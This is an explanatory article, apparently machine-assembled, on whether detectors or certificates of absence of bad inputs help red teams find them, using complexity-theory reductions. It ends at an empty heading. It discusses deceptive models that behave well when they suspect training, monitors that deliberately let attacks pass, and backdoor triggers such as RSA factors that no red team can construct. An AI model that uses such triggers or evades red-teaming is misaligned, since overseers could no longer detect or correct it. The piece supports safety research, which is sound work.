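# Does verifying the absence of bad inputs help find them for red-teaming?

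## What is the difference between checking, detecting, certifying and finding a bad input?

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave dangerously. Verification means trying to show that no such input exists. Developers would like to do both before they release a model. A tool that could tell whether a dangerous input exists may make one much easier to find, depending on exactly what the tool reports. Researchers use the words "detector" and "verification" for tools that report very different things.

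### Red-teaming and adversarial training

The term "red teaming" comes from military strategy, where a "red" team challenged the plans of a defending force, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Red Teaming*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly, as any structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for narrowing from a critical-thinking exercise about whole systems to a search for flaws in single models. But this narrower work is the part that needs dangerous inputs, and it finds many, though red teams still miss vulnerabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced models, and cites a competition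 whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against 19 AI products.

Adversarial training uses the inputs that a red team finds. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers construct inputs that should make a model fail, then train the model to recognise and handle them. The Singapore Consensus calls this a "standard but flawed defense", though it credits developers' work on robustness with making attacks far more laborious. The training repairs only the failures that somebody has found, which leaves gaps. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, lists three. Users may come across inputs that the red team never tried, attackers may search harder than the red team did, and a capable model may behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training.

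### Six tools

Suppose a coding assistant M must never insert a security hole into the code M(x) that it writes for a prompt x. A bad input is a prompt for which M inserts one. Six tools are relevant to such prompts.

| Tool | What it works on | What it gives | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | one output, often with its input | bad or not bad | a reviewer reads one piece of code and looks for a hole |
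| Existence detector | the model and a set of inputs | yes or no | "yes, some prompt under 200 words leads to a hole" |
| Certificate of absence | the model and a set of inputs | a proof that is quick to check | a proof that no prompt under 200 words leads to a hole |
| Probability estimator | the model and a distribution of inputs | an estimated probability | "about one customer prompt in ten billion" |
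| Scoring detector | one input, output or internal state | a number | 0.83 for a prompt, computed from the assistant's internal activity |
| Generator | the model and a set of inputs | a concrete bad input | the text of a prompt that leads to a hole |

The judge, C, determines which outputs count as bad for all the others. C(M(x)) is 1 when the judge finds the output bad and 0 when it does not. The Alignment Research Center calls C a "catastrophe detector", which is easy to confuse with an existence detector, but C evaluates only a single output. It may also need the prompt, because code that skips the password check is a security hole in a bank's login page but harmless in a classroom demonstration that a teacher asked for.

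Nobody yet knows how to build a fully reliable judge for a very capable model. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to use a weaker but trusted model, give it more time, and let it run experiments and question the stronger model about each part of its output. Such a judge could still miss a hole too subtle for it or flag harmless code that confuses it, and those mistakes would carry over to every other tool.

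An existence detector decides whether the set S contains at least one x with C(M(x)) = 1. A certificate of absence proves that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in S. Anyone can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the software that produced it, as they would with a detector's "no". The proof must also be quick to check. Otherwise a list of every prompt in S with the judge's verdict would qualify, and checking it would take as long as testing every prompt.

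A probability estimator takes a distribution D, which specifies how likely each input is, and estimates the chance that an input x drawn from D is bad. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose a simple version in which an input is bad if the model outputs one chosen target token (a word or fragment of a word). Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, recommended such estimates because formal verification shows only whether a bad input exists, while the proportion of bad inputs also indicates how badly a flawed network fails.

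An estimate of how likely bad inputs are can be reasonable without showing whether one exists. The Alignment Research Center imagines drawing a function at random that is equally likely to be 0 on all N of its inputs or 1 on exactly one of them. Telling these cases apart is computationally hard, so a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives a 1 is 1/(2N). This is a fair summary of what an observer with limited computing power can know, even though the true probability for any given function is either 0 or 1/N.

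A scoring detector, like a judge, handles one item at a time. But its score only tends to go with bad behaviour, so a prompt with a high score may still lead to safe code. A generator's output doesn't need the same caution, because the judge can confirm it by running the assistant once.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which complicates all six because the same prompt may yield safe code one time and insecure code the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues object that current evaluations concentrate on inputs and disregard this randomness. The simplest fix is to count the random choices as part of the input, so that each x again has one definite output.

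### What a judge can do alone

With a judge and enough time, a red team can find any bad input by trying every possible input, but this can take too long. Suppose that exactly one of N prompts is bad and the team has no clue which. Whatever order the team tries them in, the bad prompt is equally likely to be at any position, so the average number of checks is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about N/2. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Checking half of them at a billion per second would take more than 10^30 years.

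If K of the N prompts are bad, the average number of tries needed to find one falls to (N + 1)/(K + 1), so common failures turn up quickly. Real searches also have hints. Similar prompts tend to produce similar outputs, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute which changes to a prompt make a bad output more likely. The people who found the exploits in the competition had ideas about where to look. The N/2 figure applies when there are no hints, as when an assistant misbehaves only on one secret password.

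Angell and colleagues point out that a model that receives billions of queries a day will show even rare worst-case behaviour. If one prompt in a billion causes a failure, a red team that draws a million prompts from the same distribution as users' queries has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one, but a service with two billion daily queries can expect two failures a day.

### Eliciting bad contexts

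In January 2025, Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the gap between knowing and finding as a problem for AI alignment in *Eliciting bad contexts*. They considered an agent that behaves innocuously in a context A but in some sense "knows" of a related context B in which it would act maliciously, for example by planting a vulnerability in code or ignoring a security bug. They wanted a method that starts from A and produces B. Such a method is a generator in the terms used above.

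They had several uses in mind. In one, an AI model monitors another model's work, and the red team wants the input on which the monitor would deliberately let an attack pass. Another use is in debate, a training scheme in which models argue against each other before a human judge. Models in training might all avoid a certain counterargument, and finding a bad context would bring it out. The researchers assumed they would have a way to judge whether a context is bad, since one can confirm this by reading the model's output. But they expected the search to need access to the model's internals, and wrote that none of the candidate methods worked yet.

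Irving, Bloom and Korbak conceded that constructing a whole bad context might be harder for a model than knowing that one exists. For instance, a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of a published number could recognise those factors without being able to compute them. They doubted that this gap was most of the problem in practice, because solving only the cases without it would already remove a lot of risk. That argument concerns the value of a partial solution and gives no reason to think the gap is rare. A model trying to evade a red team would have reason to choose triggers that nobody can construct.

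A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* suggested that models may not store a list of situations in which they would misbehave, and may work out what to do only when a situation arises. If so, there is no stored context to extract, and a search would have to look for believable scenarios that trigger the relevant reasoning.

AISI later posed this problem to theorists in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda. It starts from the possibility that future interpretability tools might reveal a model's top-level logic while leaving many components opaque. A theorist can represent this as a small circuit, meaning a short and fully known computation, that calls "heuristic functions" whose workings nobody understands. AISI asks whether eliciting bad contexts is possible in a nontrivial way in any such setting. It also asks whether known results on the hardness of detecting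 hidden backdoors would still hold for small circuits, given that most encryption needs large ones. If bad contexts can be elicited, developers could also build training data that resembles deployment closely enough for good behaviour to carry over.

### Which inputs count

One commenter on the post argued that, with enough optimisation, almost any language model will produce almost any text, so almost no model could meet a definition of safety that forbids even a single bad context. The evidence came from attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) found that an attacker who controls one token's activations can dictate on the order of 100 tokens of output.

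Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, turned the observation into a theorem: for almost every setting of its weights, a standard transformer can produce any output embedding from some input embedding. A typical layer computes g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a bounded size, so the length of the added term f(LN(x)) never exceeds some R. An input x produces a target y when x = y − f(LN(x)). The map x ↦ y − f(LN(x)) always gives a point within distance R of y, so it sends the ball of radius R around y into itself. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves some point where it is, and that point is the required x. Since each layer can reach any target, a stack of them can too.

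The theorem shows that x exists but, as Jiang and Haghtalab stress, gives no efficient way to compute it. It also assumes direct control of the embeddings, so it does not cover ordinary typed prompts. With typed prompts, a user can often get a bad output by a simpler method, such as pasting in a vulnerable function and asking the coding assistant to repeat it. A judge who reads only the output will find a security hole.

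An existence detector that covers all possible strings would therefore return "yes" for nearly every useful assistant, including trustworthy ones. Its answer is informative only once someone has specified which inputs count. Participants in the discussion of *Eliciting bad contexts* suggested keeping only plausible text, as measured by perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model), or asking how the model behaves on inputs that nobody designed as an attack. Later experiments use similar limits. *ContextBench* (2025) requires fluent text, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) makes small changes to harmless instructions for agents that operate a computer.

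Perplexity alone can't exclude a polite request to repeat some code, because the request is fluent. Excluding it takes a judge who sees the prompt and discounts holes that the user asked for. Narrowing the set also leaves more prompts outside the certificate. The Alignment Research Center faces the same trade-off with distributions. A uniform distribution over all inputs includes every bad one but consists mostly of gibberish, while a realistic distribution may leave out the one situation in which a deceptive model would misbehave. It suggests treating the red team's own procedure as the distribution and estimating how likely that procedure is to produce a bad input, even if it never has.

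### Polynomial time, NP and witnesses

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps a procedure takes grows with n, the length of the problem's description. A polynomial-time procedure takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas searching all 100-bit strings takes 2^100, or about 10^30. "Efficient" in this literature usually means polynomial time.

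NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a polynomial-time procedure can check. "Does S contain a bad input?" is in NP if the inputs in S have limited length and if running the assistant, running the judge and confirming that an input x is in S are all efficient. The witness is the bad input. An existence detector decides the question, a judge checks a proposed witness, and a generator supplies one. S must be described precisely enough for a program to check whether an input belongs to it. A program can check whether a prompt has fewer than 200 words, but not whether it is "realistic" until someone has defined the word.

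The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. An example from the Alignment Research Center is (x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5). Making all five variables true satisfies it, so that assignment is a witness. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every formula, and most researchers believe none exists.

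A programmer could build an assistant that inserts a security hole exactly when the prompt spells out a solution to a given formula. Detecting whether that assistant has a bad input would then determine whether the formula has a solution. Detecting bad inputs in arbitrary models is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), and an efficient detector that worked on all models would contradict the widely held belief that P ≠ NP. Efficient detectors for particular kinds of model remain possible. Certifying that a model has no bad inputs raises a further problem, because there is no bad input to show as proof, and it is an open question whether a short proof of some other kind always exists.

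## How can a detector that answers yes or no be used to find a bad input?

When an existence detector returns "yes" for a set of prompts, a red team knows that the set contains a bad prompt but not which one it is. The team can find one by splitting the set, using the detector to choose a part that contains a bad prompt, and repeating until a single prompt is left. This method is called a search-to-decision reduction. Theorists usually explain it with Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which is 3-SAT without the limit of three variables per condition.

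### Solving a formula one variable at a time

A detector that says whether a formula has a solution returns "yes" for (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3). To find the solution, we first set x1 to true. The second condition then requires x3 to be true and the third requires it to be false, so the detector returns "no". Since a solution exists, x1 must be false. With x1 false, the last two conditions hold and the first becomes "x2". The detector returns "yes" when we set x2 to true, and "yes" again when we also set x3 to true. After the initial check, it took three more questions to find the solution, in which x1 is false and x2 and x3 are true.

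The Indian Institute of Science lecture slides *More NP-complete problems; Decision vs. Search* describe a method that queries the detector about both values of a variable where necessary, which takes at most 2n queries for n variables. If the detector never errs, n queries are enough, because a "no" for one value implies a "yes" for the other.

The method works because fixing a variable leaves a shorter formula that the same detector can handle. Theorists call a problem downward self-reducible if a procedure can solve it using only answers to strictly smaller instances of the same problem. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* traces many search-to-decision reductions to the fact that SAT has this property.

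### Finding a prompt token by token

Suppose the coding assistant takes prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The team asks the detector whether any bad prompt starts with one of the first 25,000 tokens. If the answer is yes, the team keeps those tokens as candidates for the first position. If it is no, the team keeps the other 25,000. Each further question halves the candidates again, and since 2^16 is 65,536, sixteen questions are enough to find one token. The team fixes that token and repeats the process for the second position, asking only about prompts that begin with it. After 20 positions, the team has asked 320 questions and has a complete bad prompt, out of about 10^94 possible prompts.

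Each extra token in the prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000 but adds only 16 questions, so a 2,000-token prompt would take 32,000 questions. Treating "blank" as one more token also covers shorter prompts. The team could save a few questions by repeatedly halving a single list of all 10^94 prompts, which takes 313. If the detector accepts only a fixed beginning, and not a set containing half the vocabulary, the team has to try tokens one by one, which takes up to 49,999 questions per position, or about a million in all.

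A yes-or-no detector speeds up the search for a bad input when it can check a whole set of inputs at once. *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding* (Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe, 2016) compares kinds of question for finding a witness, here a bad input, that is n bits long. If the team can ask whether a set contains a witness, and can choose each question after seeing the last answer, n questions are necessary and sufficient. If each question concerns a single input, which is all a judge can evaluate, the number rises to 2^n − 1.

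There is also reason to distrust any method said to find a bad prompt from very few answers, because a team could run it without a detector. If 30 answers were enough, the team could try all 2^30 possible sequences of answers, about a billion, and have the judge check each resulting prompt. Gharibian and Kamminga (2024), in *BQP, meet NP*, use this argument to show that the number of questions for SAT must grow in proportion to n, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that SAT takes exponential time). They also prove that a quantum computer would need only about log n questions if it could ask the detector about many formulas in superposition.

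### The detector must be right about every restriction

Every question after the first concerns a restriction, such as the prompts that begin with two particular tokens. The reduction therefore works only if the detector is right about every restriction the team asks about, not just about the whole assistant. A commenter on *Search versus Decision* (2019), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, described this as the difference between asking whether a solution exists and asking whether one exists between a and b. Only answers to the second kind of question lead to a solution.

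A developer might train a detector to recognise models with bad inputs from statistical patterns in their weights. Fixing the first token of the prompt doesn't change the weights, so this detector would return the same "yes" for every restriction, and answers after the first would add no information to the search.

A detector that is correct for all networks meets the condition, because for any restriction on the prompts, the team can build a new network that has a bad input exactly when some prompt within the restriction is bad. To check prompts that begin with "Write", the team builds a network that takes the other 19 tokens, puts "Write" in front of them and runs the assistant. To check prompts whose first token is in one half of the vocabulary, it builds a network that runs the assistant on those prompts and returns a fixed harmless reply to all others.

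Many detectors will be reliable only for some kinds of network, so they may give wrong answers if the restricted networks are of a different kind. A detector that is right about every transformer below a certain size would probably still work, since fixing a token adds almost nothing to the network's size. A detector that is right only about networks typical of a certain training procedure might not, because that procedure would never produce a network with a fixed first token or a filter in front of it.

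For NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, search always reduces to decision, even if the problem has no convenient restrictions of its own. The Indian Institute of Science slides prove this by converting the problem to SAT and back. The proof applies here because detecting bad prompts in arbitrary models is NP-complete. The team first writes "this model has a bad prompt" as a formula whose solutions spell out the bad prompts. It fixes one variable, which leaves a shorter formula. Then it builds an artificial assistant whose bad prompts are the solutions to the shorter formula, and runs the detector on that assistant. It repeats this until every variable is fixed. The equivalence probably fails for NP as a whole. *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1991) argues this under an assumption about doubly exponential time.

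The detour requires the detector to be right about artificial assistants that look nothing like a model a company would train, and probably no efficient detector is right about all of them. A detector that somebody can build is more likely to be right about restrictions of the real assistant, so the token-by-token search is more promising in practice.

### When the detector makes random mistakes

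If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 320 are right is 0.99^320, or about 4%. The judge will reject a wrong prompt, so a team can tell when a search has failed and restart it. The team would need about 25 attempts on average, or 8,000 questions, to succeed.

Repeating each question takes less work. If the team asks each of the 320 questions three times, for a total of 960, and takes the majority answer, the error rate per question falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The chance that all 320 majority answers are right is then about 91%.

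Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, analyse a method that needs even fewer questions. Here the target is the first bad prompt in the list, and the method gives every prompt a weight for how likely it is to be the target. Each question asks whether a bad prompt occurs at or before some position, chosen to split the total weight roughly in half. After the answer, the method raises the weights on the side that the answer favours and lowers the others, so later answers can correct a mistake. A few hundred numbers are enough to store all 10^94 weights, because the prompts between two neighbouring positions that have been asked about share the same weight.

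For N candidates and an error rate of p, the method takes about log2(N)/(1 − H(p)) questions, plus a smaller number that depends on how confident the team wants to be. H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) measures the uncertainty that errors add to each answer. The formula gives the following numbers for the 20-token prompt.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Approximate number of questions |
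|---|---|
| 0% | 313 |
| 1% | 340 |
| 10% | 590 |
| 25% | 1,650 |
| 40% | 10,700 |

Even a detector that is wrong 40% of the time would be good enough for this search, as long as its errors were independent.

### When the mistakes are systematic

Independence is a strong assumption. A deterministic detector returns the same answer however often the team repeats the question. If the detector works by random sampling, repetition averages out the sampling error but not its other errors. For example, a detector that works well on English prompts but never detects bad prompts in some rare language will return "no" for every set whose only bad prompts are in that language.

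Errors may also become more frequent as the search closes in. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the example of estimating the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Doses close to the right one produce almost the same results, so comparisons near the answer are very unreliable. The paper's algorithm accepts any answer that is close enough, and for a billion candidates it needs 2.3 times fewer samples than simple repetition. But a red team can't settle for a close answer, because if the assistant misbehaves only on a secret password, a prompt that differs from it by one character won't trigger the misbehavior.

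The survey *Average-Case Complexity* describes how, if the detector fails only on questions close to the target, an ordinary binary search recovers the first part of the witness and then gets stuck. If it found the first 12 tokens of the 20-token prompt, about 4 × 10^37 possible endings would remain.

False alarms and misses affect the search differently. Suppose the team asks about both halves at every step, which takes up to 640 questions. After a false alarm, the team splits a set that has no bad prompt. If the later answers are right, both halves get a "no", which contradicts the earlier "yes", and the team can go back after wasting two questions. A miss is a "no" for a half that contains a bad prompt. If the other half has none, it correctly gets a "no" too, and the team sees the same contradiction. It can't tell from the answers whether the "yes" or one of the "no"s was wrong, so it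 would have to search both halves to be safe.

A team that asks about only one half to save questions won't notice either kind of error until the judge rejects the final prompt. Asking about both halves may not reveal the errors either, because a miss in one half and a false alarm in the other look like a normal pair of answers. Misses are more dangerous for a red team than false alarms, which mostly waste time, because a miss on the first question, about the whole set, ends the search immediately.

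*If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2007) builds this consistency check into a search procedure for SAT. The procedure reports that a formula has a solution only after finding one, so it never gives a false positive. If the detector answers "yes" for the starting formula but the search fails, the procedure outputs three formulas, and the detector must be wrong about at least one of them.

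They then used the procedure to find the detector's own mistakes. Consider the statement "some formula of length n has a solution, but the search procedure fails to find one". A formula together with its solution is enough to confirm this statement, so it belongs to NP and someone can write it as a formula. Suppose the statement is true, and run the search procedure on it. There are three possible outcomes:

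- The detector returns "no", which is a mistake because the statement is true.
- The search breaks down partway and outputs three formulas that include a mistake.
- The search succeeds and produces a formula that has a solution the procedure can't find. Running the procedure on that formula must then fail, and the failure exposes a mistake.

For any efficient SAT detector that is sometimes wrong, this method efficiently produces, for infinitely many lengths n, at most three formulas, at least one of which the detector gets wrong. The method needs the detector's code because the formula has to describe how the detector computes its answers. An existence detector for arbitrary models can also answer questions about formulas, so a red team could in principle audit one this way before relying on it.

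### Asking all the questions at once

In the token-by-token search, each question depends on the previous answer. If one run of the detector takes an hour, 320 questions take about 13 days, no matter how many computers the team has. In *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*, Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) answered yes for sequential computation but found the answer much less clear for fast parallel computation. Many algorithms that seemed impossible to parallelise used this kind of self-reduction.

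If there is only one bad prompt, the team can ask all its questions at once. At 16 bits per token, a 20-token prompt is a string of 320 bits. For each position i, the team asks whether there is a bad prompt whose i-th bit is 1, and the 320 answers give the prompt. With two bad prompts, the answers can mix bits from both. If one prompt begins with 01 and the other with 10, the answers for the first two bits are both "yes", so the team reads off 11, which is not how either prompt begins.

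Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way around this in the 1980s, called isolation. The idea is to discard bad prompts at random until exactly one is left. The team picks a random group of bit positions, then randomly chooses whether to keep the prompts with an even number of 1s in that group or those with an odd number. Each filter removes about half of the bad prompts, so ten filters would reduce 1,000 of them to about one.

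The team doesn't know how many bad prompts there are, so it also has to guess how many filters to apply. For prompts of n bits, a random guess isolates a single bad prompt with probability about 1/n. Gharibian and Kamminga note that the probability rises to at least 1/8 if the team knows the number of bad prompts to within a factor of two.

Shai Ben-David, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Michael Luby turned isolation into a search method in which the team can ask all the questions at once. Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe's *Query Complexity and Error Tolerance of Witness Finding Algorithms* describes a version that, for an n-bit prompt, uses 4n random sets of filters and asks n questions about each set. For the 320-bit prompt, that means 409,600 questions and 1,280 candidate prompts for the judge to check. At least one of the sets isolates a bad prompt about 63% of the time. With enough computers,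 the detector would answer all the questions in an hour.

Kawachi and colleagues proved that the increase from n questions to about n² is unavoidable if the team must ask everything at once and can ask only whether a set contains a bad prompt. Their argument treats the number of bad prompts as unknown, with about n possible orders of magnitude. For a given set, the answer is almost certainly "no" if bad prompts are much rarer than some threshold and almost certainly "yes" if they are much more common. The answer is uncertain for only a few of the n orders of magnitude, so a question yields on average only about 1/n of a bit of information. Identifying a prompt takes on the order of n bits, so the team needs about n² questions. A team that can wait for each answer before asking the next question avoids this increase, because it can choose questions that address what is still uncertain.

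A filter that took account of the model might isolate a bad input with probability greater than 1/n, though there is probably little room for improvement, even for a procedure that reads the whole circuit. Ben Daniel proved in *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (2026) that if any efficient procedure succeeded with a fixed probability, however small, then small circuits, one for each problem size, could solve every problem in NP. Few theorists believe that such circuits exist. Holger Dell and colleagues had earlier proved the same implication only for success rates above 2/3. It is still unknown whether an efficient procedure can achieve a success rate between about 1/n and 1/log n.

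Isolation also makes the restriction condition harder to meet, because the detector has to handle sets such as "prompts with an even number of 1s among these 160 bits", which have no meaning as text. A detector that analyses what prompts mean may do much worse on these sets than on prompts that share a beginning. A compromise is to ask about all 50,000 possible next tokens in parallel and then move on to the next position. This takes a million questions in 20 rounds, or 20 hours with 50,000 copies of the detector running, and every question is about prompts that share a beginning.

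### Detectors that are right on average

NP-hardness describes the worst case, which a trained model is unlikely to be. A detector might be right about most trained models and fail only on contrived ones. Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby designed their method to find out whether such a detector is still good enough to find a bad input.

Ordinary binary search may not work with a detector that is sometimes wrong. Each question depends on the earlier answers, and the questions converge on the witness, so many of them may be among the few that the detector gets wrong. The isolation method instead chooses its questions without looking at any answers. *Average-Case Complexity* considers the case of a single witness of m bits, where the team asks about each bit separately. If the detector is wrong on at most a fraction δ/m of these questions, the search fails on at most a fraction δ of the problems.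 With 320 bits, succeeding on 90% of models would require an error rate below about 0.03%. When there may be many witnesses, the method must also isolate one of them, and the error rate must stay below 1/m², which is about 0.001% for 320 bits.

Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe raised the tolerable error rate to the order of 1/m with an error-correcting code. The code turns the witness into a longer, redundant string from which one can recover the original even if some bits are wrong. They ask the detector about the bits of this string. Every codeword in their code has as many 0s as 1s, so the answers also show whether the filters left exactly one witness. About half the answers are "yes" if they did, clearly more than half if several witnesses are left, and almost none if the filters removed them all.

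If there is only one bad prompt, a method by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin tolerates far more errors, including systematic ones. It uses many questions of the form "is there a bad prompt with an odd number of 1s in this random group of bits?" The detector may be wrong on almost half of them, provided it does better than chance by some margin ε. The method then produces a list of about n/ε² candidates, and the judge picks out the bad one. This helps if the detector's fixed errors are scattered among the questions, but not with the detector that is blind to a certain language. That detector would always return "no", which is no better than chance because the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

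Ben-David and colleagues proved that if every NP problem has an efficient detector that is right on most random instances, then every NP problem also has an efficient search method that works on most random instances. According to *Average-Case Complexity*, the theorem extends from uniformly random instances to any distribution that an efficient program can generate. Training a network from random starting weights is such a program, so the theorem covers trained models.

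But the theorem's assumption is very strong. It would also make it possible to reverse the one-way functions that encryption depends on, which are easy to compute but hard to undo. A developer with one good detector for one kind of model can't rely on the theorem, because the filtered questions are a different problem from the one the detector was built to solve.

The developer can test the detector on those questions directly, for example by training models with a known bad prompt planted in them and asking the detector about every restriction on the path to that prompt. Each restriction contains the planted prompt, so every "no" is a miss. If the misses cluster near the end of the path, the detector may not help a red team find a bad prompt, even if it is very accurate on whole models.

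## When is it easy to know that a bad input exists but hard to find one?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described a model that behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. A red team could read this model's code, understand when it would misbehave, and still be unable to write the input. Adversarial training would never trigger the failure. If somebody later factored RSA-2048 and the factors appeared in the model's input, it would misbehave in the real world.

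Suppose the coding assistant inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a factor of RSA-2048 other than 1 and the number itself. We know that such factors exist, so we know that bad prompts exist, and a judge can confirm one with a single division. If we had a detector that could always tell whether a restricted set of prompts contains a bad one, the token-by-token search would still find one quickly. But nobody has such a detector for this assistant, even though we know the answer for the full set of prompts.

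### The factoring records of 2026

From February 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had factored had 829 bits. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, then factored the 862-bit RSA-260 and posted a 130-digit factor online. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone could confirm the result by dividing. Sixteen days later came an 896-bit number, whose two 135-digit factors appear in Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*. Weis, who works at Anthropic, found them with the company's model Claude. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor), according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

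According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026), these records came from moving existing factoring software to graphics processors, without any new mathematics. The site estimates that RSA-2048 would take 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit number, or about a trillion GPU-years. The estimate extrapolates from a formula for very large numbers that ignores practical limits such as memory, so it is reliable to an order of magnitude at best. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had also found cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys, but that 2048-bit keys remain secure. A large quantum computer could factor RSA-2048, though the largest number that *Is RSA broken?* lists as factored on quantum hardware is 21.

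### Proving that 91 has factors without finding them

Fermat's little theorem can show that a number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding those factors. It states that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. To test 91, we calculate the remainder when 2^90 is divided by 91. Squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time, we get 4 for 2^2, 16 for 2^4, 74 for 2^8, 16 for 2^16, 74 for 2^32 and 16 for 2^64. Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, we multiply 16 × 16 × 74 × 4 and divide by 91, which leaves 64. The remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime, so 91 is composite, but the test doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13.

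The remainder 64 happens to help factor 91. Its square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 91, so 91 divides 64² − 1 = 63 × 65, and 63 shares the factor 7 with 91. For a product of two random primes as large as those of RSA-2048, the chance of such a coincidence is negligible.

Passing the test does not prove that a number is prime. With 3 in place of 2, the composite number 91 passes, because 3^6 = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, and so 3^90 = (3^6)^15 leaves remainder 1. Better tests avoid this error, and since 2002 mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test that is always right.

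Suppose that for each number N there is an assistant that inserts a hole when the prompt contains a factor of N other than 1 and N. This assistant has a bad prompt exactly when N is composite. A fast, always-correct test for primes can therefore determine whether any given assistant of this kind has a bad prompt.

This detector can't guide a search for a bad prompt. After establishing that one exists, the next step would be to check whether any bad prompt begins with certain digits, but a test for primes shows only whether N has any factor at all. Restricting the assistant to prompts that begin with those digits produces an assistant outside the family the detector works on.

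A detector that could determine whether a given range contains a factor of N could factor N by repeatedly halving the range. For example, the smaller factor of 91 is at most 9, because 10 × 10 is more than 91. The detector would find no factor from 2 to 5 but would find one from 6 to 7. It would then rule out 6, leaving 7. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 has at most 1,024 bits, so the same method would find it in about 1,024 questions. An efficient existence detector that was right about arbitrary models would therefore break RSA encryption. With existing tools, people can know that a bad prompt exists from a theorem about the whole set of prompts, but that theorem gives no information about parts of the set.

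### Problems that always have a solution

Every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, so "find the prime factors of N" is a search problem that always has a solution. Complexity theorists call the class of such problems TFNP if proposed solutions are also short and quick to check. The reasons why solutions exist vary widely. *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Beame, Cook and colleagues, 1995) gives an example that relies on the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two must share a hole.

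Given a prime p and a list of n numbers, where 2^n is greater than p, the task is to find two different subsets of the list whose products leave the same remainder when divided by p. Such a pair must exist because there are 2^n subsets and at most p remainders. For p = 13 and the list 2, 5, 7, 11, there are 16 subsets, and 2 × 11 = 22 and 5 × 7 = 35 both leave 9. When p has thousands of bits, nobody knows an efficient way to find a pair. Beame and colleagues note that the task is at least as hard as the discrete logarithm problem (recovering the exponent from the remainder of a power), on which some encryption depends.

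One example comes from hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short fingerprint. There are more texts than fingerprints, so some texts must share one. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and nobody has found one for widely used functions such as SHA-256. If an assistant inserts a security hole whenever its prompt contains a SHA-256 collision, then bad prompts must exist, but no red team knows how to write one.

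An existence detector that judges only whole assistants returns "yes" for every assistant like these, so its answer gives the red team no information that could speed up a search.

A detector for a different yes-or-no question might help. For example, deciding whether N has a factor below k is exactly as hard as factoring N. Other total problems may have no equivalent yes-or-no question. Beame and colleagues proved that if every program could consult a particular oracle, an extra source of answers, each of the classes they study would contain a standard search problem that is not equivalent to any decision problem. A detector for arbitrary formulas would still find collisions in that setting, but it would have to solve problems harder than that. Nobody has proved the non-equivalence for ordinary computers, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

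One of these classes includes the problem of finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees exist. The transformer embeddings in Jiang and Haghtalab's result are fixed points of this kind. Attackers still often find embeddings that produce a chosen output, because searching an individual network can be much easier than searching in the worst case.

### When checking an answer is easy too

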